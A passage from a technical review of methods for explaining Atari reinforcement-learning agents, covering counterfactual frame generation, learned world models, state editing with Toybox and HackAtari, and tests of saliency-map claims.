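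These figures are invented, but the problem is general. A method that selects frames because they change the agent's action collects mistakes as well as sensible responses. Because it searches for these frames instead of drawing them at random, it may also find mistakes that would be extremely rare in ordinary play.

Adversarial attacks deliberately search for these mistakes. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) shows that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples solve the same mathematical problem of finding the input x′ closest to x for which the network gives a chosen different output. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent. Olson and colleagues also recognized the problem and rejected the probability of the new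 action as a measure of quality, because it can be high for obviously fake frames and for adversarial examples with changes too small to see.

The result depends on what "closest" means. Suppose the ball covers four pixels, each 150 grey levels brighter than the background. Moving it to a new place changes eight pixels by 150 levels each. A faint pattern could instead change all 7,056 pixels by 3 levels each.

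| Measure of distance | Moving the ball | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 180,000 | 63,504 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1,200 | 21,168 |

If adding a faint pattern and moving the ball both make the agent go down, a search that minimizes squared changes will produce the faint pattern, even though the agent also responds properly to the ball. A search that minimizes absolute changes will move the ball instead.

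Generative models make faint patterns less likely by limiting the search to images that resemble the training frames. A generator can still make errors, such as drawing a strange smudge or a second submarine that happens to change the action. The risk also depends on how the method uses the agent. SAFE-RL includes −log π(a′ | s′) in its loss, where π is the agent itself, so training rewards the generator for exploiting any weakness in the agent. GANterfactual-RL trains against the discriminator's prediction of the action, so its validity figure is closer to an independent test, which may be one reason it is lower.

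The same doubt applies to one of Rupprecht and colleagues' findings. They searched for frames that made a driving agent brake, found one that showed an empty road, and concluded that the agent brakes unnecessarily. That may be true, but the search selected for high braking values, so it could also have found a generated image that causes an error no ordinary image of an empty road would cause. Running the agent on empty roads in the simulator would show whether it brakes there.

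*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the real process it represents. A frame that changes the agent's action is always correct evidence of how the network responds to that frame. To draw a conclusion about the game, a researcher must also show that the frame corresponds to it correctly.

One solution is to search only among situations that the simulator can reach. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared this approach with a version of GANterfactual-RL that works on lists of numbers instead of images. Their agent moved bicycles between stations in a simulated bike-sharing system. They checked whether each method's situations obeyed simple rules, such as that a station cannot hold more bicycles than it has room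 for. The rules held in 82 percent of the situations generated by GANterfactual-RL, compared with 100 percent for three methods that searched the simulator.

The searches took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation on average, while the trained generator took less than a millisecond. A search through the simulator can still select situations where the agent makes a mistake, but such a mistake can occur in the game itself, so finding it is useful.

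### Diffusion methods

Diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures, have largely replaced older generators in work on image classifiers. To edit a picture, a method adds some noise and then removes it step by step, nudging each step toward the classifier output the researcher wants.

Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, used the loss

L = λ_c L_class + λ_p L_perc + λ_l L₁

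in which L_class favors the new label, L_perc keeps the overall appearance similar and L₁ limits the changes to individual pixels. At each step, the method allows changes only near the 5 or 10 percent of pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive. One of its tests used street scenes and a classifier that decides whether a car should continue or slow down. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, made the process about three times faster by keeping the amount of noise fixed. Their method stops as soon as the probability of the new label passes a chosen threshold.

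Both studies explain single-image classifiers, not game-playing agents. To use these methods on an Atari agent, a researcher would have to generate a whole stack of frames with consistent motion. The pictures would probably be sharper than StarGAN's, but the selection problem would remain, because the classifier's own sensitivity determines where the edit is made and, in FiRe, the change of label determines when it stops. A realistic picture can also make a network's error harder for a person to notice.

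### Testing a policy inside a learned simulator

A counterfactual frame shows one moment. A learned world model, which is a network that predicts the next frame from earlier frames and the agent's action, can continue from there. If the agent acts on each predicted frame and then receives another, the world model replaces the simulator.

Robotics researchers now use video models in this way because tests on real robots are slow and expensive. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) ran robot policies in a video model and used a vision-language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The video model reproduced the robot arm's movements well but was less accurate with objects the arm touched. The tests still ranked the policies correctly. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025)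 used Google's Veo video model to test the company's robot policies.

Researchers usually check such a simulator by comparing each policy's success rates inside it and in reality. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the main measure of agreement as the correlation between the two rates. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the correlation was 0.989 over eight policies, and the comparison took 100 hours of computing on high-end hardware. *RoboScape* (2025) used a conventional simulator as the reference instead of reality, and compared versions of one policy saved at different points in training. The correlation was 0.953 for its own world model and much lower for two others.

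These are strong results for ranking policies, but a correlation doesn't show that the success rates are right. If three policies succeed 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time in reality and 35, 55 and 75 percent in the video model, the correlation is 1. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its simulator than in reality. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that predicted and real success rates don't always match, although the rankings are useful.

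Predicted and real success rates can also correlate highly in a test where the policy never sees a generated frame. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the world model received the first image and the actions a policy had taken, in order, and predicted the resulting video. Across six policies, the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. This shows that the model predicts the consequences of actions well, but the test did not measure how the policies would respond to generated frames, which is what matters for an edited frame.

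Editing a scene takes the model away from the situations on which others have checked it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an artifact of the model. An edit that puts the ball or a robot's cup in an unusual place could cause similar errors even with a familiar policy.

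### Observation edit or state edit?

Suppose a researcher trains a world model on recordings of Pong and connects an ordinary Pong agent to it. The model stores no variable for the ball's height, and its only record of the game may be the last few frames. The researcher paints the ball lower in these frames and lets the model generate the frames that follow.

In the original simulator, the painted ball would vanish in the next frame. The world model, however, uses the painted frames as its record of the game, so if it works well, the ball keeps moving from its new position and the agent can hit or miss it. The change is therefore both an observation edit for the agent and a state edit for the learned simulator.

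For the original Pong, however, the edit is still an observation edit, because the console's variables have not changed. The console might also be unable to draw the frames that follow. The learned simulator's rules may differ from the game's; for instance, the ball might pass through the edge of the paddle or slowly fade away. Such an edit can support a claim about how the agent plays in the learned simulator, but extending that claim to Pong requires evidence that the two simulators agree in the edited situation.

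The answer changes if the agent trained inside the world model, because the world model is then the agent's game. In the same way, Intervenidar was the game for Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent, regardless of which frames the original cartridge could draw.

Some world models keep a compressed code instead of a few frames. A researcher can change the code and have the model generate a frame from it, which resembles a state edit even more closely. But a number in the code need not correspond to one game variable. Changing it might lower the ball, move the opponent's paddle and alter the score together, so the researcher can't easily hold everything else fixed, as a test of tracking requires.

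Randomness causes a similar difficulty. If a researcher runs a world model once with an edit and once without it, the two videos may differ by chance as well as because of the edit. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, developed counterfactual world models to deal with this when comparing actions. Their model starts from a recording of what happened, for example after the agent stood still, and predicts what would have happened if the agent had jumped. One version finds the random noise that would make a diffusion model reproduce the recording, then generates the new outcome from the same noise. Kim and colleagues change the action rather than the frame or the state, and they use the method to train agents, but reusing the noise could also help isolate the effect of an edited object.

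Hybrid simulators avoid much of the ambiguity. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a driving system called OmniDreams that generates the sensor images, while a conventional simulator handles the traffic and the physics. Changing a car's stored position in the conventional simulator is an ordinary state edit. The learned part only renders the scene, but it could still draw the car badly or leave it out, so the researcher has to check that the image matches the stored position.

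## Changing the game state and letting the simulator draw the frame

To edit the state, a researcher has to know which variable holds, for example, the ball's position, and be able to write to it. The standard Atari emulator provides the picture and the 128 bytes of memory but doesn't label the bytes. Toybox replaces the games with rewritten copies that have named variables, while HackAtari keeps the original games and overwrites their memory as they run.

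### Rewriting the game: Toybox

Tosch and colleagues wrote Toybox versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders in Rust. Each game keeps its variables in two structures. "Config" holds settings that normally stay the same throughout an episode, and "State" holds everything that can change between frames. A researcher can edit both from Python without changing the game's code.

One of their edits changes the direction in which the Breakout ball starts. The procedure is roughly as follows:

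1. Start a game, pause it and export the state.
2. Change the ball's direction. Leave the paddle, the bricks and the score as they are.
3. Load the edited state back into the game.
4. Let Toybox draw the frame, and pass it to the agent as usual.
5. Run the agent until it clears the level, loses the ball or reaches a time limit of four minutes of play.
6. Return to the saved state and repeat, with the same direction or a new one.

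Tosch and colleagues started the ball in 72 directions, 5 degrees apart. The agent coped with nearly all of them but sometimes struggled when the ball started vertically. It then kept the ball bouncing straight up and down in the middle of the board, hitting it with the exact center of the paddle and making no progress. The researchers discovered this by watching the agent play, since the low score alone would not have revealed it.

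Some researchers had suggested that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks. A tunnel lets players score quickly because the ball then bounces around above the wall. Tosch and colleagues also tested this popular claim. They removed all but one of the bricks in a column and measured how long the agent took to hit the last one, then repeated this for every brick on the board. An agent that seeks out tunnels should finish quickly in any column.

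The median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps. An agent trained for 50 million steps was quick mainly in the center column, and one trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right. Both sent the ball to their usual places whatever the board looked like. This is good evidence that these two agents, which were trained with the same method, have no general tunnel-digging strategy, but the test covered no others. They may still dig one particular tunnel in ordinary play out of habit.

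Tosch and colleagues needed several edits to Amidar to test whether an agent had learned to avoid enemies. During training, the enemies followed a fixed timetable. The researchers replaced it with three other rules: the movement pattern usually attributed to the game, random turns at junctions, and chasing the player on sight. They also started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well, but only because it pressed the jump button at the very start, which let the player get past enemies. When the researchers also disabled jumping, the player died quickly under all three new rules. They conclude that such agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies and may have memorized the enemies' paths.

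In Space Invaders, the player can hide from enemy fire under three shields. The researchers removed two of them to see whether the agent would use the remaining one more. The agent stayed in its preferred places, as it did with all three shields or none.

The Toybox games imitate the originals closely but not exactly. The original source code isn't public, and written descriptions contain errors. The Atari manual for Breakout mentions a row of bricks that isn't in the game. To check the imitation, Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three methods and compared the results in Toybox and the emulator. The scores were similar and the agents' rankings were roughly the same, except in Space Invaders, where Toybox has only the first level. The tests with edited states used agents trained in Toybox, so applying the results to agents trained on the original games also requires assuming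 that the imitations are close enough.

### Overwriting the original game's memory: HackAtari

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original games but overwrites cells in their memory, using earlier researchers' findings about which cells store the positions, colors and other properties of the objects on the screen. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colors of the cars, and writing 0 into each of them makes all the cars black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, so writing the same number into all of them makes the cars travel in line.

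A researcher could use the same approach to move the opponent's paddle in Pong at a single moment:

1. Save the emulator's full state.
2. Write a new height into memory cell 21.
3. Run the emulator for one frame. The console's program draws the picture as it runs, so the paddle appears at its new height only in the next frame, when the ball has also moved a little.
4. Pass the frame to the agent, and record its action probabilities or let it play on.
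5. Restore the saved state and run the same steps without the edit, for comparison.

The choice of cell matters because Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, cells 21 and 50. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game overwrites a new value in cell 50 at the next step without using it. Only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle. A researcher who changed cell 50 and saw no reaction might conclude that the agent ignores the opponent, although the edit had not moved the opponent's paddle. Checking the next frame would reveal the mistake.

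Most HackAtari variations last longer than one moment. Some overwrite memory at every step, and others change the game once, at the start of an episode. HackAtari can also recolor objects by replacing pixel values in the finished frame, which is an observation edit, so a reader has to check how a particular variation works before treating it as a state edit.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Researchers discovered that Pong agents rely on the opponent by studying agents whose reasoning people can read. Delfosse and colleagues built these agents to turn each frame into a list of objects, calculate relations such as distances, and choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. In Pong, one of these agents chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

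This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely. The paddle may even be a more reliable signal than the ball, since the ball flickers on the screen. The researchers then tested these agents and ordinary image-based ones in two altered versions of Pong.

In the first version, the opponent was invisible. A game of Pong goes to 21 points, so the final score ranges from −21 to 21. Image-based agents trained with PPO fell from an average score of 16.4 to the level of random play, about −20.7, and DQN agents' scores dropped similarly.

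The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers hid the paddle by erasing its pixels or by changing a color in memory, but in both cases only the picture changes, so the test works like an observation edit. HackAtari's "hidden_enemy" option, as Blüml and colleagues describe it, instead removes the opponent from the list of objects that object-based agents receive. An image-based agent would presumably still see the paddle, so this option can't be used to repeat the original test on such an agent.

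In the second version, the opponent freezes after returning the ball and stays still until the agent hits it. At each step while the ball is moving toward the agent, HackAtari overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent's paddle marks where it last hit the ball rather than the ball's current height.

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of image-based agent in this version. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN, and IMPALA collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The table also includes the scores of people who had practiced for 10 to 15 minutes.

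| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

Agents can still learn to play Pong when the opponent is frozen. In the earlier HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues found that the scores of PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent froze, but PPO agents trained against the frozen opponent reached 18.1.

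With the invisible opponent, the agents may have failed only because a court with one paddle was new to them. The frozen opponent avoids this problem because the game draws every frame with two normal paddles and a ball. The drop in score with the frozen opponent is therefore better evidence that the agents used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

The evidence from the frozen opponent is also inconclusive. A paddle that stands still while the ball approaches is new to the agent too, and the final score doesn't show where the agent moved. Most of the agents also scored several points more than random play against the frozen opponent, so they probably made some use of the ball. An agent that follows the opponent should miss the ball by moving toward the opponent's height. To test this, a researcher could save a moment when the ball is approaching low on the screen, move only the opponent's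 paddle to the top, and check whether the agent goes up or down.

The saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, and the agents did depend on the opponent's paddle. But the maps don't show whether an agent used that paddle to find the ball or, as a good player might, to aim the ball away from the opponent. Freezing the opponent can distinguish the two, because a player that only aims away from the opponent should still be able to return the ball.

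Image-based agents don't always learn this shortcut. The difference between IMPALA's two scores is small enough that it may be due to chance. Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents that received images of the objects with the background removed, and these agents' score fell only from 18 to 12. The opponent was presumably still visible in these images, so the shortcut may depend on details of the training and the input.

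### Testing agents on easier games

Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to 17 Atari games with 32 variations. Earlier studies had mostly made games harder, so a lower score could mean that the agent had learned a shortcut or that the game was more difficult. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked for changes that would let people keep or improve their scores. For example, they stopped the cars in Freeway, removed the monkeys and coconuts in Kangaroo, and moved the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels.

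The tests covered the six kinds of image-based agent from the Pong table, although C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, and most came from public collections. Each agent played 30 episodes per version. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, so a few lucky games have little effect.

For comparison, the researchers recruited people online and gave each of them one of 15 games. The participants practiced the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers excluded 32 who had stopped playing properly or had technical problems, which left 128 in the analysis.

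| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
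| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other image-based agents did even worse. Even the three-pixel shift in Space Invaders, which people often don't notice, reduced the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 475. The performance of the decision-tree agents from the Pong study dropped least, by about 20 percent overall.

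To compare games with different scoring systems, Blüml and colleagues calculated a relative change:

PC = [(M_edited − R_edited) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

M is the player's score and R is the score of random play. In Pong, people gained 3 points, a change of +55 percent, because they had been only about 5 points better than random play. IMPALA lost 3 points, a change of −10 percent. The DQN agent fell from 19 to −15, a change of −86 percent, but its final score is about the same as people's score in ordinary Pong. The study therefore shows that people adapt better than agents to these changes, but not that they play the altered games better. In Breakout with the red paddle and ball, for example, IMPALA still scored 76, compared with 10 for people.

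The comparison also favored people in two ways. They always played the altered version last, so they had more practice by then, although Blüml and colleagues suggest the players may also have been tired. Some people may also have known what to expect, since the sample instruction page for Freeway included the line "All cars are stopped." These advantages probably don't explain a fivefold improvement in Frostbite, but they could explain small gains like the one in Pong.

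Two nearly identical changes can also give opposite results. In the table's version of Freeway with stopped cars, PPO failed and IMPALA did well. In a second version, labeled "stop all cars edge", PPO's score rose from 31 to 39, while IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11. Testing a single arrangement of the cars is therefore not enough to conclude whether an agent can cross a road without traffic.

It is unclear why IMPALA did better. Its larger network is one possible reason, since Blüml and colleagues' main text describes all the other image-based agents as using an older, simpler design. But the appendix describes the PPO agents as using an IMPALA-style network too. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the difference, because PPO did about as badly as DQN in many games. The researchers also mention IMPALA's training method as a possible reason.

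### When an easier game takes away the reward

When the researchers remove the monkeys in Kangaroo, even an agent that tracked them perfectly would lose the points it earned by punching them. A score of zero shows that the agent has not learned to climb to the joey, but it doesn't show that the agent tracked the monkeys poorly. Similarly, Seaquest agents can't earn points from shooting when the researchers remove their targets.

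One way to check for this is to train a new agent on the altered game, as Witty and colleagues did with their benchmark agents in Amidar. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO in the first HackAtari study:

| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the altered game | Trained and tested on the altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
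| Boxing: one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway: cars all one color | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four games, agents trained on the altered version did about as well as agents normally do on the original. The low scores in the middle column therefore reflect what the original agents had learned. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained on the altered version scored zero. People could finish these versions easily, but the agents never found the reward at the end of the level during training. These versions are therefore not easier in every respect for an agent that learns from rewards by trial and error.

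### Practical limits of state edits

A game may undo an edit even when the researcher has changed the right variable. In Toybox's Amidar, the enemies follow a timetable, so an enemy that a researcher moves jumps back to its scheduled position at the next step. For their edits to last, Tosch and colleagues had to replace the timetable with a rule that uses the enemy's current position.

An edit can also break relations that the game normally maintains between its variables. Suppose a brick-breaking game stores a list of bricks and, separately, the number remaining. If a researcher deletes a brick from the list but doesn't change the number, the level might never end. The frame would look normal, so the researcher could easily mistake the fault for strange behavior by the agent. Running the edited game for a while, with a simple test player or a person at the controls, should reveal many such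 faults.

Repeated edits raise another problem. Write T(s, a) for the game's rule that takes a state s and an action a and gives the next state, and E for the edit. If the researcher edits the state once, the next state is

T(E(s), a)

and after that the game follows its ordinary rule. If the researcher edits the state at every step, each new state is

E(T(s, a))

so the edit becomes part of the rule, and the agent is in effect playing a different game. Pong with the frozen opponent is an example. The final score depends on thousands of decisions, many of them in positions that the agent reached because of its own earlier mistakes. Such a test is useful for finding out whether an agent can cope with a changed game. For a claim that the agent tracks a particular variable, a single edit followed by a few steps of play is easier to interpret, because less has changed, although the older images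 in the agent's stack may then conflict with the new one.

The timing of repeated edits also matters. If the program overwrites memory only once per decision and the emulator runs four frames in between, the opponent's paddle may move slightly before the program puts it back. The paddle might then appear to tremble instead of standing still.

Finally, many researchers have no access to the game state. In 2018, Tosch and colleagues considered their Breakout tests virtually impossible to run in the emulator without a lot of work to find the right memory cells. HackAtari's developers have since done this work for more than 33 games, but it has to be repeated for every new game. A commercial game that runs on its owner's servers may not let outsiders read or write its memory. A physical robot's surroundings have no stored state to overwrite, so a researcher who wants to change the position of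 a cup without editing the camera image has to move the real cup.

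## Testing saliency-map claims by changing the game state

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to check explanations that other researchers had based on saliency maps. They changed the game in ways that should make no difference if an explanation was right, then made new saliency maps to see whether the original pattern held.

### Forty-six claims from eleven papers

Atrey and colleagues began with 90 papers that cited the original work on one of four kinds of saliency map, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. The four kinds are maps made by blurring, maps made by object masking, gradient maps, which show how fast the network's outputs change when a pixel changes slightly, and attention maps, which come from networks with a built-in step for selecting parts of the frame.

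| Kind of map | Claims | Propose what the agent learned | Tested further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur and similar | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Every claim treats the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 of them (87 percent) also propose what the agent has learned. For example, when an Enduro agent had only 13 cars left to pass, its saliency map shifted from the cars to the counter, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance".

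Only three claims, or 7 percent, came with further evidence. Two are from Annasamy and Sycara, who tested one agent with the extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man and another with an upside-down formation of ships in Space Invaders. The third is from Rupprecht and colleagues, who suspected that their Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen and checked by watching it play.

The Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man claims came from images that a network had generated, not from heat maps of a frame. At most 1 of the other 44 claims had further support. Seventeen of the 46 claims come from one paper, *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018), so the percentages partly reflect one group's way of writing.

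### Stating a claim so that it can fail

Some of the claims are hard to test at all. One explanation of a Seaquest agent was that it shot at a diver it had "misunderstood as an enemy", and Atrey and colleagues see no clear way to show that such a claim is false. They recommend a standard form with three parts:

X is salient ⇒ the agent has learned R, and so it does B

X is a set of things a person can identify in the frame, R is something the network has learned to compute from the pixels, and B is behavior over many frames. In the Breakout example, the bricks (X) are salient, the agent has learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel (R), and so it moves the paddle to send the ball there (B). The diver claim could take this form too. If the agent treats divers as enemies, it should fire at a diver about as often as at an enemy in the same place.

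To test a claim, a researcher edits the game state without changing the meaning of X and makes a new map. Atrey and colleagues reason that the network no longer changes after training, so if it has learned R, the same things should stay salient. This is the weakest step in the method, because a trained network can depend heavily on an object's pixels in one situation and very little in another, as with the strong Pong agent whose map barely highlighted the approaching ball. A changed map is therefore evidence against the claim but doesn't refute it.

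Whether an edit changes the meaning of X depends on what else it alters, so Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes:

| Class of edit | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changes | same | same | Adding faint noise that misleads the network |
| Semantics-preserving | changes | changes | same | Mirroring a symmetrical board |
| Fat-hand | changes | changes | changes | Moving the player to a new position |

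"Fat-hand" is a term from research on causation for an intervention that unintentionally changes relevant things other than its target. How an edit is classified depends on the concept being tested. Moving the ball in Breakout leaves a tunnel intact but changes the distance between the ball and the paddle, so the edit is semantics-preserving for a claim about the tunnel but fat-handed for a claim that depends on that distance. The scheme doesn't cover the painted coin, which changes the pixels and what a person would take the scene to mean, but not the game state.

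### Moving the Breakout tunnel

Atrey and colleagues used A2C to train agents to play Breakout and Amidar, and made gradient, blur and object-masking saliency maps. They chose their hypotheses by watching episodes and noting striking or popular interpretations.

The first claim was about tunnels in Breakout. In an ordinary frame, the blur map strongly highlighted a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which seems to suggest that the agent aims for it. The researchers shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways. The highlighting on the tunnel weakened after a shift to the left and strengthened after a shift to the right. The researchers also mirrored the brick pattern, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. In both cases, the highlighting did not appear on the mirrored tunnel with the same pattern and strength.

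Mirroring only the bricks can change how the agent needs to move the paddle. If the ball and paddle stay on the right while the tunnel moves to the left, the ball has to leave the paddle at a different angle to reach the tunnel. An agent that aims at tunnels should then act differently, and different pixels may affect its actions.

Mirroring the ball and paddle as well largely answers this objection, because each move to the left becomes the matching move to the right. The blur score adds up the squared changes in all the outputs, so swapping "left" and "right" doesn't affect it. An agent that played exactly the same way on both sides would therefore have a mirrored map. However, the edit must also mirror the ball's direction of motion and the older images in the stack, and the paper mentions only the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks.

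Even if the mirroring was perfect, the result shows only that the agent treats the two sides differently. It may still aim at tunnels on the side where it usually digs them. Atrey and colleagues accordingly conclude that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels" and that the highlighting depends heavily on location.

They judged the maps by eye and did not measure where the agent sent the ball, although part of the claim is that the agent moves the paddle to aim. Tosch and colleagues, from the same laboratory, measured this in their test with one brick left in a column and found no general tunnel strategy. The two studies support each other, but Tosch and colleagues tested agents trained with PPO, while the saliency-map study used A2C. The idea of a tunnel strategy came from a DQN agent, which neither study tested.

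### Rewriting the Amidar score

In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. This suggested that the agent used the score to guide its actions. Since the game is deterministic, the agent could infer from the score how far it had got in a familiar run and what to do next.

Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways while the agent played. They ran 50 samples and recorded the reward and the average saliency in a box of 25 by 15 pixels around the score for the first 1,000 steps. The reward varied with the edit, mainly because the agent died early in some versions, but saliency followed nearly the same course as in ordinary play. The researchers then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency, giving the following coefficients in Atrey and colleagues' appendix:

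| Edit to the score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Set to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed all game at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Start at 3,000 and fall by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

These correlations are weak. Even at the highest, 0.286, one quantity accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the other. The main text describes the object-masking results as statistically insignificant for all but one edit, but in the appendix three of the four are significant. This error matters little because the calculated p-values are probably too small anyway, since successive steps of a game are not independent observations.

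The method may itself create some correlation, because an early death affects both the reward and saliency values. When an agent died before step 1,000, the researchers kept its reward at the last value and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps.

Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that saliency does not determine behavior, since similar maps went with quite different rewards. The maps did accurately highlight the score as important, because changing it harmed the agent's play. An agent that relies on the score just as heavily when the number is misleading would have the same saliency but get less reward. The maps did not show how the agent used the score, so they could not reveal whether it was using the score as a general guide or to follow a memorized list of moves.

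The edited scores are also inconsistent with the rest of the game. The renderer draws a falling score correctly, but Amidar never takes points away, and a score of 3,000 doesn't fit a board on which the player has painted almost nothing. When the score jumps, the images in the frame stack are inconsistent with one another. The agent may have played worse because of these inconsistencies, even if it doesn't use the score to guide its normal play. A milder test would change the score by a few points and check whether the agent makes the move it usually makes at the new score.

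### Moving the Amidar enemies

Atrey and colleagues had the impression from watching the maps that enemies became more salient when close to the player. The natural explanation is that the agent has learned to notice and avoid nearby enemies.

The researchers first looked for the pattern in 1,000 frames of ordinary play by comparing the saliency of each of the five enemies with its distance from the player, counted in horizontal plus vertical steps. They then edited the game, moving salient enemies closer to the player or further away, and measured saliency again. A negative correlation means closer enemies are more salient.

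| Enemy | Masking, ordinary play | Masking, enemy moved | Blur, ordinary play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

For object masking, the slopes were close to zero, from −0.008 to 0.004 in ordinary play and from −0.033 to 0.013 after the edits. The −0.298 given for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because its p-value of 0.35 fits the smaller figure. If so, only enemy 4 clearly shows the expected pattern.

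The main text of the paper by Atrey and colleagues reports no correlation for the blur method, but the appendix shows that in ordinary play all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, each with a highly significant result. After the researchers moved the enemies, only enemy 1 still showed the pattern, and more weakly. If these figures are right, people watching the maps were correct that closer enemies were more salient, but distance was mostly not the cause, which recordings alone could not have shown. Amidar's enemies follow a timetable, so they come close to the player at particular moments, and something else about those moments may have raised their saliency.

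The edited data are limited, however. The correlations and p-values for object masking imply only about 110 to 150 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5, and samples of that size could easily miss a true correlation of −0.15. For gradient maps, the appendix gives a slope, correlation and p-value of exactly zero for every enemy. A correlation of zero should have a p-value of 1, so these zeros look more like a failed measurement than evidence that distance has no effect.

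The researchers also moved only enemies that were already salient. An enemy's high saliency at one moment is partly due to chance, so it may fall after any move, whether toward the player or away, which could hide an effect of distance. They again measured saliency but not behavior. A direct test of the hypothesis that the agent avoids nearby enemies would be to put an enemy in the agent's path and see whether the agent turns away. Tosch and colleagues came closer to this test when they changed the enemies' movement rules. They found that agents may have memorized the enemies' paths, which would explain why distance mattered so little.

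### Saliency maps of edited games

In all three case studies, the researchers edited the game state and then used a saliency method on the result. If s is the original state, E the edit, F the renderer and S the saliency method, they compared

S(F(s)) with S(F(E(s)))

The renderer can draw the edited frame F(E(s)), but the saliency method S then blurs it, masks parts of it or computes gradients from it. The comparison therefore still includes the agent's reaction to patches the game would not draw. For example, shifting the bricks changes what lies under each blur, so the saliency map may change partly because the blur now removes different edges.

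A researcher can test how the agent itself responds to the edit without using S, either by comparing the action probabilities π(F(s)) and π(F(E(s))) or by letting the game continue and watching the play. The rewards in the Amidar score test showed this way, without a map, that the agent depended on the score. Testing the map is still worthwhile for finding out whether people can trust interpretations of such maps, as Atrey and colleagues wanted to do.

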